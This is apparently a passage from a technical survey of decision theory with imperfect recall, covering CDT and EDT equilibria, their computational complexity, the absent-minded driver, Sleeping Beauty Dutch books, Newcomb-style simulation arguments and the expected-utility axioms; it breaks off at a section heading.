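Suppose an agent passes through a single information set twice. It gets 1 for choosing A both times, 2 for choosing B both times, and 0 for choosing one of each. If it plans to always choose A, switching to B on only one visit would lower its payoff from 1 to 0, so the plan is a CDT equilibrium. But the plan is not optimal, because a plan to always choose B would get 2.

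An EDT equilibrium has to withstand this second kind of change. It is a strategy that the agent cannot improve by adopting a new rule at one information set and applying it on every visit to that set. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it is evidence for. If the agent chooses B now, this is evidence that it also chooses B on the other visit, whether that visit is in the past or the future. (Researchers usually pair this test with halving beliefs.)

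If the agent chooses A with probability *p* on each visit, its expected payoff is *p*² + 2(1 − *p*)². The table shows all three CDT equilibria.

| Plan | Expected payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Always A | 1 | Yes | No |
| A with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes | No |

The plan in the last row is the worst one available. It passes the CDT test because both actions are worth 2/3 on a single visit. Choosing A yields 1 if the agent also chooses A on the other visit, which has probability 2/3, and choosing B yields 2 if it also chooses B, which has probability 1/3.

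When the agent has only one information set, changing the rule there means changing the whole plan, so every EDT equilibrium is optimal. The driver has one information set, and his only EDT equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. With several information sets, an EDT equilibrium can be a poor plan. The password user is never absent-minded, so he visits each information set once and the two tests are identical for him. Entering L twice passes both tests because he can do better only by changing his rule at two information sets together.

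Every ex ante optimal plan is therefore an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but the converses are false. Tewolde and colleagues give a single problem in which all three concepts differ. The agent chooses L, C or R at one information set, which it may visit twice, and X or Y at another. It gets 5 for playing L, then R, then X; 1 for R, then Y; and 0 for anything else.

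- Choosing C, with X planned for the second set, yields 0. No change on a single visit helps, so this is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because the agent could toss a fair coin between L and R on every visit and expect ½ × ½ × 5 = 5/4.
- Choosing R and then Y yields 1. This is an EDT equilibrium, because L is useful only if the agent later chooses X, and X is useful only if it has chosen L.
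- Tossing a fair coin between L and R, then choosing X, yields 5/4, which is the best it can do.

The EDT test has two advantages for judging a plan from the outset. It allows only changes the agent could have planned, and it rejects more of the bad plans.

### How hard are these equilibria to find?

The CDT test is easier to carry out. On a single visit, the value of a randomised choice is an average of the values of its actions, so the agent only has to check each action. For the EDT test, the agent also has to check randomised rules. In the problem with C, L and R, switching from C to always L or always R gains nothing, but tossing a coin to choose between L and R gains 5/4. No simple general method for this check is known.

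*Imperfect-Recall Games* compares how hard it is to find each kind of plan. An exact solution may require irrational probabilities, so the table gives results for approximate solutions. "High precision" means the permitted error may be exponentially small in the size of the tree. "Moderate precision" means the error shrinks only polynomially.

| Task for a single agent | High precision | Moderate precision |
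|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any plan reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a fixed limit on actions per information set | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS is a class of search problems in which a series of small improvements must eventually end at a solution, though it may take very many steps. CLS is a similar class for improvements on a continuous scale. Researchers believe CLS is the smaller class, which would make CDT equilibria easier to find. Without the limit on the number of actions, no algorithm can find an EDT equilibrium in polynomial time, even at moderate precision, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

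Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a CDT equilibrium is CLS-hard even without absent-mindedness, when the agent never visits an information set twice. Their 2023 proof that the problem belongs to CLS covered only cases with a known lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set it can reach. The 2024 paper removes this restriction by measuring each gain by how much it raises the expected payoff at the start of the problem. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a choice, an improvement worth 1 there counts as only a millionth. The paper argues that this measure suits AI agents and teams, which should care about how well the whole plan performs.

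It also asks whether these results make CDT reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. They show that such an agent can find a CDT equilibrium more easily, but it may not find a good one. In the problem with A and B, suppose the agent picks a starting value of *p*, with every value equally likely, and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises its payoff. If it starts above 2/3, it ends up always choosing A, and if it starts below, it ends up always choosing B. It therefore settles on always choosing A, the worse plan, a third of the time. Looking for a better equilibrium brings back the original difficulty, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any CDT equilibrium, or any EDT equilibrium, reaches a given payoff.

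### When other players are involved

A single agent always has an optimal plan, so it always has an equilibrium of both kinds. With several players, a game can have one kind of equilibrium without the other. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, give the example of an absent-minded driver who is running from a policeman. She escapes if she takes the first exit while he waits on the highway, or if she passes both exits while he waits at the first. If she takes the second exit, a camera there ensures that he catches her. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he loses 1. Otherwise, both get 0.

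If she continues with probability *p* and he waits at the first exit with probability *q*, her expected payoff is

*p*²*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

For any *q* above zero, this curve bends upwards as *p* varies, so one of its ends is better than anything in between. (If *q* is zero, she should exit.) She therefore wants either to continue at both exits or to leave at the first. But if she does either for certain, the policeman will wait in the right place and she will want to switch, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Since each player has only one information set, the game has no EDT equilibrium either.

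It does have a CDT equilibrium, in which she continues with probability about 0.62 and he waits at the exit with probability about 0.45. Given his behaviour, her two actions are equally good on a single visit. However, her expected payoff in this equilibrium is only 0.38, and she would get 0.55 by always exiting if he did not change his behaviour.

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has a CDT equilibrium. Their proof generalises Gilboa's treatment of the driver. They replace each absent-minded player with several agents, one for each possible visit to an information set, and assign the agents to visits at random without telling them which visit is theirs. The new game has perfect recall, and an argument like John Nash's shows that it has an equilibrium in which all agents assigned to the same information set behave alike, which gives an equilibrium of the original game. The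 proof relies on thirding beliefs, and it is an open question whether the result holds for other beliefs.

They also define stricter versions that cover information sets the players do not expect to reach. The strictest requires a strategy to be the limit of strategies that pass the test when every player has a small chance of taking each action by mistake. With perfect recall, this matches a standard concept in game theory and would rule out the faulty plan of the user who remembers his first entry. It does not rule out the forgetful user's plan to enter L twice. If he has a 1% chance of error at the first entry, L is worth 0.99 at the second and R only 0.02. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach allows an arguably unrealistic equilibrium in the password problem, and suggest that some situations call for giving players more control over their future actions.

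The complexity results for games with several players also favour the CDT concept. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, finding an approximate CDT equilibrium is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with perfect recall. Even deciding whether an exact EDT equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution.

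### Choosing the whole plan in advance

In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) have players choose whole strategies rather than single actions. In their "ex ante sequential equilibrium", players make this choice before the game begins and are committed to it. The strategies must be optimal even at information sets that the players do not expect to reach, but each player compares only strategies that prescribe the same behaviour throughout an information set. With perfect recall, this definition is equivalent to the usual definition of sequential equilibrium.

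This approach rules out choosing L twice in the password problem, because a user who picks a whole strategy at the first entry would choose R both times. In the stop-or-continue problem, it also keeps the best plan, which is to stop in state 1, continue in state 2 and pick *r*. On seeing state 1, the agent would like to continue and pick *l* instead, but Halpern and Pass do not allow a switch that applies to state 1 alone.

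They also define the driver's beliefs differently. A belief about a point in an information set is the probability of reaching that point at some time, given that the agent reaches the set at all. Under his best plan, the driver gives probability 1 to the first exit and 2/3 to the second. These need not add up to 1, because he can reach both on the same trip. Only the probabilities of the points where an agent could first enter the set must add up to 1. The first exit is the only such point for the driver, and a rule has the same value there as in the bar.

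Halpern and Pass also let a player draw a behavioural strategy at random before the game and then follow it throughout. The driver fleeing the policeman can then toss a fair coin once to decide whether to continue at both exits or take the first. If the policeman also chooses his position with a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy, and she escapes half the time. That is better than the 0.38 she expects in the CDT equilibrium, but she has to remember the result of her coin toss at every exit.

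Halpern and Pass say explicitly that their players must remember which strategy they chose. They illustrate this with a problem like stop-or-continue, but with symmetric payoffs. The agent gets 2 for stopping in either state. If it continues, it gets 3 for picking the action that matches the state and loses 6 for picking the other. One optimal plan is to stop in state 1, continue in state 2 and pick the action that matches state 2. The mirror image of this plan is equally good, and both are worth 2.5. An agent that remembers the problem but not its choice can work out that both plans are optimal, but not which one it is following. If it continues and then guesses, it expects to lose 1.5, so it would do better to stop in both states and get 2.

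Commitment is a separate requirement. In the stop-or-continue problem, an agent that sees state 1 must stop even though it would rather continue and pick *l*. If it could switch and remember doing so, the information sets would no longer describe its knowledge correctly, as Halpern had already noted for the driver. Halpern and Pass therefore analyse reconsideration in a related game, where changing strategy causes less of a problem. Their main definition suits an agent that follows fixed instructions, such as a program or a well-drilled team, but is harder to apply to a person who may forget what he decided or change his mind.

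## What should a forgetful agent believe about where it is, and can its bets be exploited?

Researchers pair the CDT test with thirding beliefs and usually pair the EDT test with halving beliefs. Philosophers have mostly compared these beliefs using the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she remembers no earlier waking and can't tell what day it is. She knows all this in advance. The question is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

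The tree for this problem starts with the coin toss. The heads branch passes through one waking and the tails branch through two. Beauty cannot tell the three wakings apart, so they form one information set. The tails branch passes through this set twice, which makes her absent-minded.

"Halfers" answer ½ because Beauty was certain to wake whichever way the coin landed, so waking seems to give her no evidence about it. "Thirders" answer ⅓ because, if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

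### Two rules for belief

Both answers come from general rules that apply to any decision tree. Thirding beliefs give a point *h* in an information set the probability

P(*h*) / (average number of visits to the set),

where P(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* under the agent's strategy. Halving beliefs start with complete courses of events. A course *z* that passes through the information set gets the probability

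P(*z*) / (probability of reaching the set at all),

and the agent then divides this equally among the visits within *z*. In Beauty's case the average number of visits is 1.5, and she is certain to reach the set.

| Waking | Probability that it happens | Thirding belief | Halving belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |
| Tails, Monday | ½ | ⅓ | ¼ |
| Tails, Tuesday | ½ | ⅓ | ¼ |

Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules in 1997, calling them "consistency" and "Z-consistency". They had no firm view about which was right. Tewolde and colleagues trace what they call "generalised thirding" and "generalised double halving" to these two definitions, respectively. Generalised double halving assigns probabilities only to complete courses, while Z-consistency assigns them to individual points, but the formulas are identical once the agent splits each course's probability equally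 among its visits. If the agent is not absent-minded, each course passes through the set at most once, and thirding and halving also agree.

### A bet that looks good at every waking

Piccione and Rubinstein used a tree of the same shape to show how an agent with halving beliefs can lose money. In Beauty's terms, suppose someone offers her the same bet each time she wakes. She gains 1.1 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. With halving beliefs, she values the bet at ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 1 = 0.05, so she accepts.

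However, she accepts twice if the coin lands tails, so her expected payoff as of Sunday is ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 2 = −0.45. With thirding beliefs, she would value the bet at ⅓ × 1.1 − ⅔ × 1 = −0.3 and refuse it.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'". Beauty loses only on average, since she still comes out ahead after heads. To guarantee a loss, a bookmaker needs a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004. With slightly adjusted payoffs, it works as follows:

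| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | −15 | +16 |
| Bet offered at each waking | +11 | −10, twice |
| Total | −4 | −4 |

A halfer who considers each bet separately expects to gain 0.5 from it, but she ends up losing 4. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't, because he offers the second bet every time she wakes.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes how halfers can avoid exploitation. Kai Draper and Joel Pust, building on work by Frank Arntzenius, pointed out that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would refuse the second bet. If she accepts it now, she expects to accept it at any other waking too, so she counts the loss after tails as 20. The bet is then worth ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.5 to her.

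Draper and Pust also found a Dutch book that works against some halfers even if they follow EDT. Suppose the experimenters tell Beauty on Monday what day it is. If she simply rules out Tuesday, her probability for heads rises from ½ to ½ / (½ + ¼) = ⅔. She would then accept a bet that gains 8 after heads and loses 15 after tails. If on Sunday she accepted a bet that loses 10 after heads and gains 11 after tails, she loses 2 overall after heads and 4 after tails.

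"Double halfers" avoid this by keeping their probability for heads at ½ after learning that it is Monday. The generalised rule gives the same answer, because "told that it is Monday" is a new information set that Beauty passes through once whether the coin lands heads or tails, and applying the formula there gives ½. Under this rule, Beauty recalculates her probabilities at each information set instead of updating the beliefs she held at the previous one.

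### Counting the second waking twice

An agent can also lose by combining thirding beliefs with EDT. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can accept a bet that loses 3 if the coin landed heads and gains 1 if it landed tails. As a thirder, she gives tails a probability of ⅔. If she treats her choice as settling what she does at both wakings, she expects to gain 2 after tails, so she values the bet at ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3 = ⅓ and accepts. But the coin is fair, so on average she loses ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½.

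Her mistake is to count the second waking twice. Her thirding beliefs already give tails extra weight because tails brings an extra waking, and EDT then adds the payoff from that waking. A bookmaker can exploit this by first selling her, on Sunday, a bet that gains 2.6 after heads and loses 2.4 after tails. Across all the bets, she loses 0.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

The halfer who counts only the present bet makes the opposite mistake by leaving out the second waking. The table shows the values of the two bets at a waking under each combination of belief and decision theory.

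| | Gain 1.1 after heads, lose 1 per waking after tails | Lose 3 after heads, gain 1 per waking after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Value on Sunday of always accepting | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| Thirding with CDT | −0.3 | −0.33 |
| Halving with EDT | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| Halving with CDT | +0.05 | −1 |
| Thirding with EDT | −0.97 | +0.33 |

An agent that combines thirding with CDT, or halving with EDT, always gets the sign of a bet's value right. Suppose a course of events has probability *P*, includes *n* visits and pays *x* on each visit if the agent accepts. From the outset, always accepting is worth the sum of *Pnx* over all courses. With thirding and CDT, the agent calculates this sum divided by the average number of visits. With halving and EDT, it calculates the sum divided by the probability of reaching the information set. Both divisors are positive, so the sign stays the same. With halving and CDT,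 the agent adds up *Px* instead, which gives courses with more visits too little weight. With thirding and EDT, it adds up *Pn*²*x*, which gives them too much.

For simple bets like these, this rules out a Dutch book. If every bet the agent accepts has a positive expected value from the outset, the bets combined do too, so they cannot lose money in every case.

Rachael Briggs gave a more general proof in 2010. According to Conitzer, it shows that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in variants of it.

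Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer's working paper *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022) covers choices that affect what happens later, as the driver's do. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself, such as where one is or what time it is.) Tewolde and colleagues credit the paper with the result that ex ante optimal plans are always EDT equilibria, and EDT equilibria are always CDT equilibria. So under either pairing, an agent with the best plan has no reason to abandon it. But an agent with a worse plan may also have no reason to change it, which doesn't happen with simple bets.

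### When the rooms look different

Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. Even an irrelevant detail can make a difference. In "Technicolor Beauty", a variant by Michael Titelbaum, she sees a red piece of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, and a second coin determines the order. Seeing red rules out the combination in which the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. The other three combinations of coin tosses are equally likely, and the first coin landed heads in only one of them, so on the usual interpretation a halfer's probability for heads falls to ⅓. The same happens if she sees blue.

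The coloured paper removes Beauty's absent-mindedness, because no path through the tree reaches "saw red" twice. Halving and thirding therefore have to agree. Briggs counts it against halving that an irrelevant colour can move the halfer's answer from ½ to ⅓. John Pittard has suggested interpreting halving differently, so that the answer stays at ½.

Conitzer's own variant avoids this dispute. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. When she wakes in a white room, three combinations of coin results are equally likely, and in two of them the second coin landed on "opposite". Thirding and both interpretations of halving therefore give "opposite" a probability of 2/3.

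On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that gains 22 if the second coin lands on "grey" and loses 20 if it lands on "opposite". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet that gains 9 for "opposite" and loses 24 for "grey".

| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +22 | −20 |
| Bet offered in white and black rooms | −24 | +9, twice |
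| Total | −2 | −2 |

Beauty expects to gain 1 from the Sunday bet, so she accepts it under both CDT and EDT. In a white room, a follower of CDT values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses it. A follower of EDT notices that she would face the same problem in the black room with the colours reversed, so accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black one. She therefore counts a gain of 18 for "opposite", which makes the bet worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4. She accepts it in both rooms and loses 2 overall whatever happens, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

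Conitzer traces the error to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty is in a white room, she counts the gains from accepting in a black room. But she leaves out the one case where accepting in a black room loses money, because being in a white room rules it out. In that case, the room is black on Monday and grey on Tuesday.

The EDT test in Oesterheld and Conitzer's result avoids this error because it treats a choice as settling only what the agent does on other visits to the same information set, and the white and black rooms belong to different sets. An agent that follows this rule would refuse the second bet, as a follower of CDT would. But an evidential decision theorist needs a reason to limit the evidence to one information set. If a choice in one white room is evidence about a choice in another, it is hard to see why it would not also be evidence about a choice in a black room.

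### Can bets settle what Beauty should believe?

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the general method behind these arguments, which is to turn the puzzle into a decision, work out what each candidate belief recommends, and ask whether the recommended actions are reasonable. Dutch books are a special case of this method.

A bet tests a belief and a decision theory together. Beauty can refuse Hitchcock's second bet because she gives tails a probability of ⅔, or because she gives it ½ and expects to lose twice if the coin lands tails. An observer who saw only her bets could not tell which. In the paper on evidential decision theorists, Conitzer acknowledges that this makes the question hard to resolve cleanly. He suggests first using variants of the problem to decide between CDT and EDT. If his Dutch book gives us good reason to reject EDT, halfers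 can no longer use EDT to escape Hitchcock's Dutch book.

An agent may also choose badly for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. The agent that chooses A twice, when B twice would pay more, is certain to make two visits, so thirding and halving both give each visit a probability of ½. Neither set of beliefs would lead a follower of CDT to abandon the worse plan.

Beauty could avoid losing bets without using beliefs about her position by deciding on Sunday which bets to accept and following that policy whenever she wakes. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) shows that she can also be immune to Dutch books if she follows the Kelly criterion, choosing bets that maximise the expected growth rate of her wealth rather than her expected payoff. Her strategy is then the same whether she assesses it before the experiment or on waking.

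For example, suppose that at each waking she can stake a fraction *f* of her wealth on tails at even odds. On Sunday, the expected logarithm of the factor by which her wealth will grow is

½ log(1 − *f*) + ½ × 2 log(1 + *f*),

which is highest at *f* = ⅓. On waking with thirding beliefs, she gets the same answer by maximising ⅓ log(1 − *f*) + ⅔ log(1 + *f*). Her wealth is multiplied at each waking, so the logarithms add up in the same way as the payoffs of simple bets.

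Dutch books can therefore rule out some combinations of beliefs and decision rules, which is useful when designing or advising an agent. They are weaker evidence about what the agent should believe, because a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT can agree on every bet in the original problem and still disagree about how likely heads is.

### Why would the driver continue with probability 0.53?

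The same combinations give different answers for the absent-minded driver. His best plan in the bar is to continue with probability 2/3. This plan is unstable if he has halving beliefs but controls only his present action. He gives probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, so continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, while exiting is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein note that their modified test fails with these beliefs.

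| Beliefs | What the driver takes his choice to settle | Probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | The present exit (CDT) | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Halving | Both exits (EDT) | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Halving | The present exit (CDT) | About 0.74 | About 1.32 |
| Thirding | Both exits (EDT) | About 0.53 | About 1.28 |

Milano and Perea defend the answer in the last row without relying on EDT. They describe the driver's situation using six "centred" states, each of which combines one of three final destinations with one of two time periods. If the driver continues with probability *p*, he gives the disastrous area a probability of 1 − *p*, home *p*(1 − *p*) and the motel *p*², and divides each probability equally between the two periods.

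Seeing an exit rules out the state in which he has already taken the first one. That state had probability (1 − *p*)/2, so the other five have a total probability of (1 + *p*)/2. After he updates, home has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*) and the motel has probability 2*p*²/(1 + *p*). His expected payoff is therefore (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), the same expression that Schwarz found. It is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

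Milano and Perea support this answer with a theorem about bets. They consider one bet offered before the trip and another offered at every exit, both on whether the driver avoids the disastrous area. If he gives this a probability of *p* before the trip and *q* at an exit, he is immune to a sure loss from these bets exactly when

*q*/(1 − *q*) = 2*p*/(1 − *p*).

The odds of avoiding the disastrous area have to double when the driver sees an exit. Milano and Perea show that their method of updating doubles them, and conclude that theirs is the only plan that is both optimal at an exit and immune to a sure loss.

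Milano and Perea's answer differs from 2/3 because they let the driver choose *p* as if the choice applied to both exits, including one he may already have passed. They present the news he gets at the exit as their departure from most of the literature, but that news does not explain the difference. After he updates, he gives probability 1/(1 + *p*) to being at the first exit, which is the ordinary thirding belief, and Aumann, Hart and Perry reach 2/3 from the same belief.

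Their theorem instead assumes that when the driver considers a bet, he counts only its payoff at the present exit, because he has "no immediate control" over what he does at the other one. It therefore supports thirding beliefs for a driver who assesses bets in this way, but it does not single out 0.53. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 and has thirding beliefs also meets the condition. He gives probability 4/5 to avoiding the disastrous area, so his odds rise from 2 to 1 in the bar to 4 to 1 at an exit.

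Suppose the driver who continues with probability 0.53 evaluates bets the same way he decides whether to exit. At each exit, someone offers him a bet that loses 3 if he ends up in the disastrous area and gains 1 if he does not. If he assumes that his choice at one exit also determines his choice at the other, he values accepting at about 0.45 and takes the bet, but he loses about 0.36 per trip on average. He is making the thirder's mistake of counting the second waking twice.

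Milano and Perea might reply that the driver reasons in the same way at both exits, so it is natural to suppose that if he steered differently at one, he would do so at the other. They use this argument against Gilboa and others who treat the driver as two agents. But he would also reason about bets in the same way at both exits, and he has no more control over his steering at the other exit than over his betting there. The case for 0.53 depends on treating steering and betting differently, so it needs a relevant difference between them.

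### Beliefs that lead CDT to the best plan

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether combining thirding with CDT can help even when the agent forgets nothing. ("Anthropics" here refers to beliefs about one's own position.) They start with Newcomb's problem, a standard case in which CDT and EDT disagree. An agent can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A powerful predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, while CDT recommends taking both because the choice cannot change what is already in them.

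But the predictor might make its prediction by simulating the agent. Taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, while taking one box in reality costs the agent $1,000. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, CDT favours taking one box by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the problem can have the structure of Sleeping Beauty. Suppose it tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random, and the agent chooses once. After tails, it runs a simulation, so the agent chooses twice, once in the simulation and once in reality. The probability of being in the simulation is ⅓ under thirding and ¼ under halving.

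With a $1,000,000 prize, a follower of CDT takes one box whether it has thirding or halving beliefs. With a smaller prize, the two beliefs can lead to different choices. If the opaque box might contain $2,500, always taking one box earns $1,875 on average and always taking both earns $1,625. With thirding beliefs, taking one box looks better by ⅓ × $2,500 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $167, but with halving beliefs it looks worse by $125, so the agent takes both boxes and earns less on average.

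Cooper and colleagues then consider cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. In one example, Dorothea has to decide whether to cooperate with her twin Theodora. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each of two occasions with probability

1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Dorothea can imagine that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each occasion, does what the majority do with probability 5/6, and does the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so with thirding beliefs she assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one. CDT can then recommend the policy that is best from the outset, even though Theodora may not simulate anybody.

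An exact model of this kind works only if the dependence can be written as a particular type of polynomial. If the dependence is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it. Cooper and colleagues also give a more direct rule for assigning beliefs, "generalised generalised thirding", which works whenever the dependence is differentiable. Under this rule, CDT can recommend any ex ante optimal policy, but it may also recommend policies that are not ex ante optimal.

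Changing the agent's beliefs cannot always rescue CDT. If the dependence is discontinuous, so that a tiny change in the agent's policy can cause a sudden jump elsewhere, then in some problems no reasonable theory of beliefs about position makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The method also assumes that actions taken at different times are independent random draws once the policies are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. The version of CDT they use also works poorly when the agent cannot randomise, even in much simpler problems, such as that of the driver without a coin.

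## Do the theorems behind expected utility assume memory?

The bets offered to Sleeping Beauty test how an agent turns beliefs into choices, on the assumption that it should maximise expected utility. Decision theorists defend that assumption with several theorems. Some concern how an agent ranks its options at a single moment, and a forgetful agent can meet their conditions as easily as any other. Others start from how an agent behaves over time, and these depend on memory.

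### Ranking lotteries at one moment

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about a single moment in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible final outcome. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, states the axioms in a modern form:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
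- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance *p* of A to the same chance of B, when both come with C the rest of the time.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

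An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Independence is the axiom people most often break. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a cautious gambler prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. But she also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since she now risks getting nothing either way. Each lottery in the second pair is equivalent to a 2/3 chance of playing the matching lottery from the first pair and a 1/3 chance of getting nothing, so independence requires her to rank both pairs the same way. No utilities fit both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, her first choice implies that $1 million has more than half the utility of $3 million, and her second implies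 that it has less than half.

None of the axioms mentions time or memory. An agent could satisfy all four at every moment while remembering nothing from one moment to the next. Piccione and Rubinstein build the axioms into their definition of a decision problem, so the absent-minded driver satisfies them by assumption, and his conflict must come from something other than violating them.

### What counts as a state of the world

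Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences over acts. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the agent does not know which state is actual. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, it chooses as if it had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences in some event, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those consequences are.

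The agent's choice of act must not affect which state is actual, so "I am at the second exit" does not count as a state. The table below shows the problem with treating it as one. Suppose the driver cannot randomize and adopts one rule for the whole trip.

| Rule | He is at the first exit | He is at the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 | 4 |
| Always continue | 1 | 1 |

The driver's argument for exiting assumes that each column has probability ½ whatever he does. But if he adopts the rule in the top row, the probability of the right-hand column drops to zero. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one way to resolve the paradox is to stop maximising expected utility at information sets where the agent's actions affect the probability of each point.

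In the bar, the driver can avoid the problem by using states he does not influence. Suppose a fair coin lands at each exit, showing "continue" or "exit", whether or not he looks at it. There are then four equally likely states.

| Plan | Continue, continue | Continue, exit | Exit, continue | Exit, exit | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the coin | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Always continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
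| Always exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The driver's choice of plan does not affect how the coins land, so this table meets Savage's requirement. At an exit, the difficulty returns if he assumes that his choice settles what he does at both exits. He avoids it if he follows Aumann, Hart and Perry and holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed, because the probability that he is at the second exit is then the same whichever action he is considering.

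### A coin at every exit

An observer might still accuse the driver of breaking independence. The expected utility of a mixture of two lotteries is an average of theirs, so an agent that satisfies the axioms never prefers the mixture to both of them. Yet the driver would rather toss a fair coin at every exit, for an expected payoff of 1.25, than always exit or always continue. Mixing those two rules would mean tossing one coin in the bar to choose between them, and its expected payoff is only 0.5.

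He also seems to violate betweenness, a condition weaker than independence that Gul and Lantto (1990) study in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. Under betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries must be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The driver is indifferent between always continuing and continuing with probability 1/3, because both rules are worth 1. The table shows what happens if he uses a fair coin to choose between these two rules.

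| What the driver does | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Continues with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin in the bar to pick one of these rules | 1/3 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin at every exit to pick one of these rules | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

Tossing the coin in the bar produces a true mixture, since every probability in that row is the average of the two above it. The driver is indifferent, as betweenness requires. Tossing the coin at every exit produces a different lottery. He is twice as likely to get home because he can now follow one rule at the first exit and the other at the second.

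The driver therefore breaks no axiom. The value of a lottery to him is 4 times the probability of getting home plus the probability of reaching the motel. This is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, as the theorem requires, but not in *p*, the probability of continuing, because he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The axioms apply to lotteries over final outcomes, and a rule that the driver will carry out twice is not such a lottery. An observer who sees him pay to randomise between two rules he likes equally can't draw any conclusion about his preferences without knowing how often he will apply the result.

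### The dynamic argument for independence

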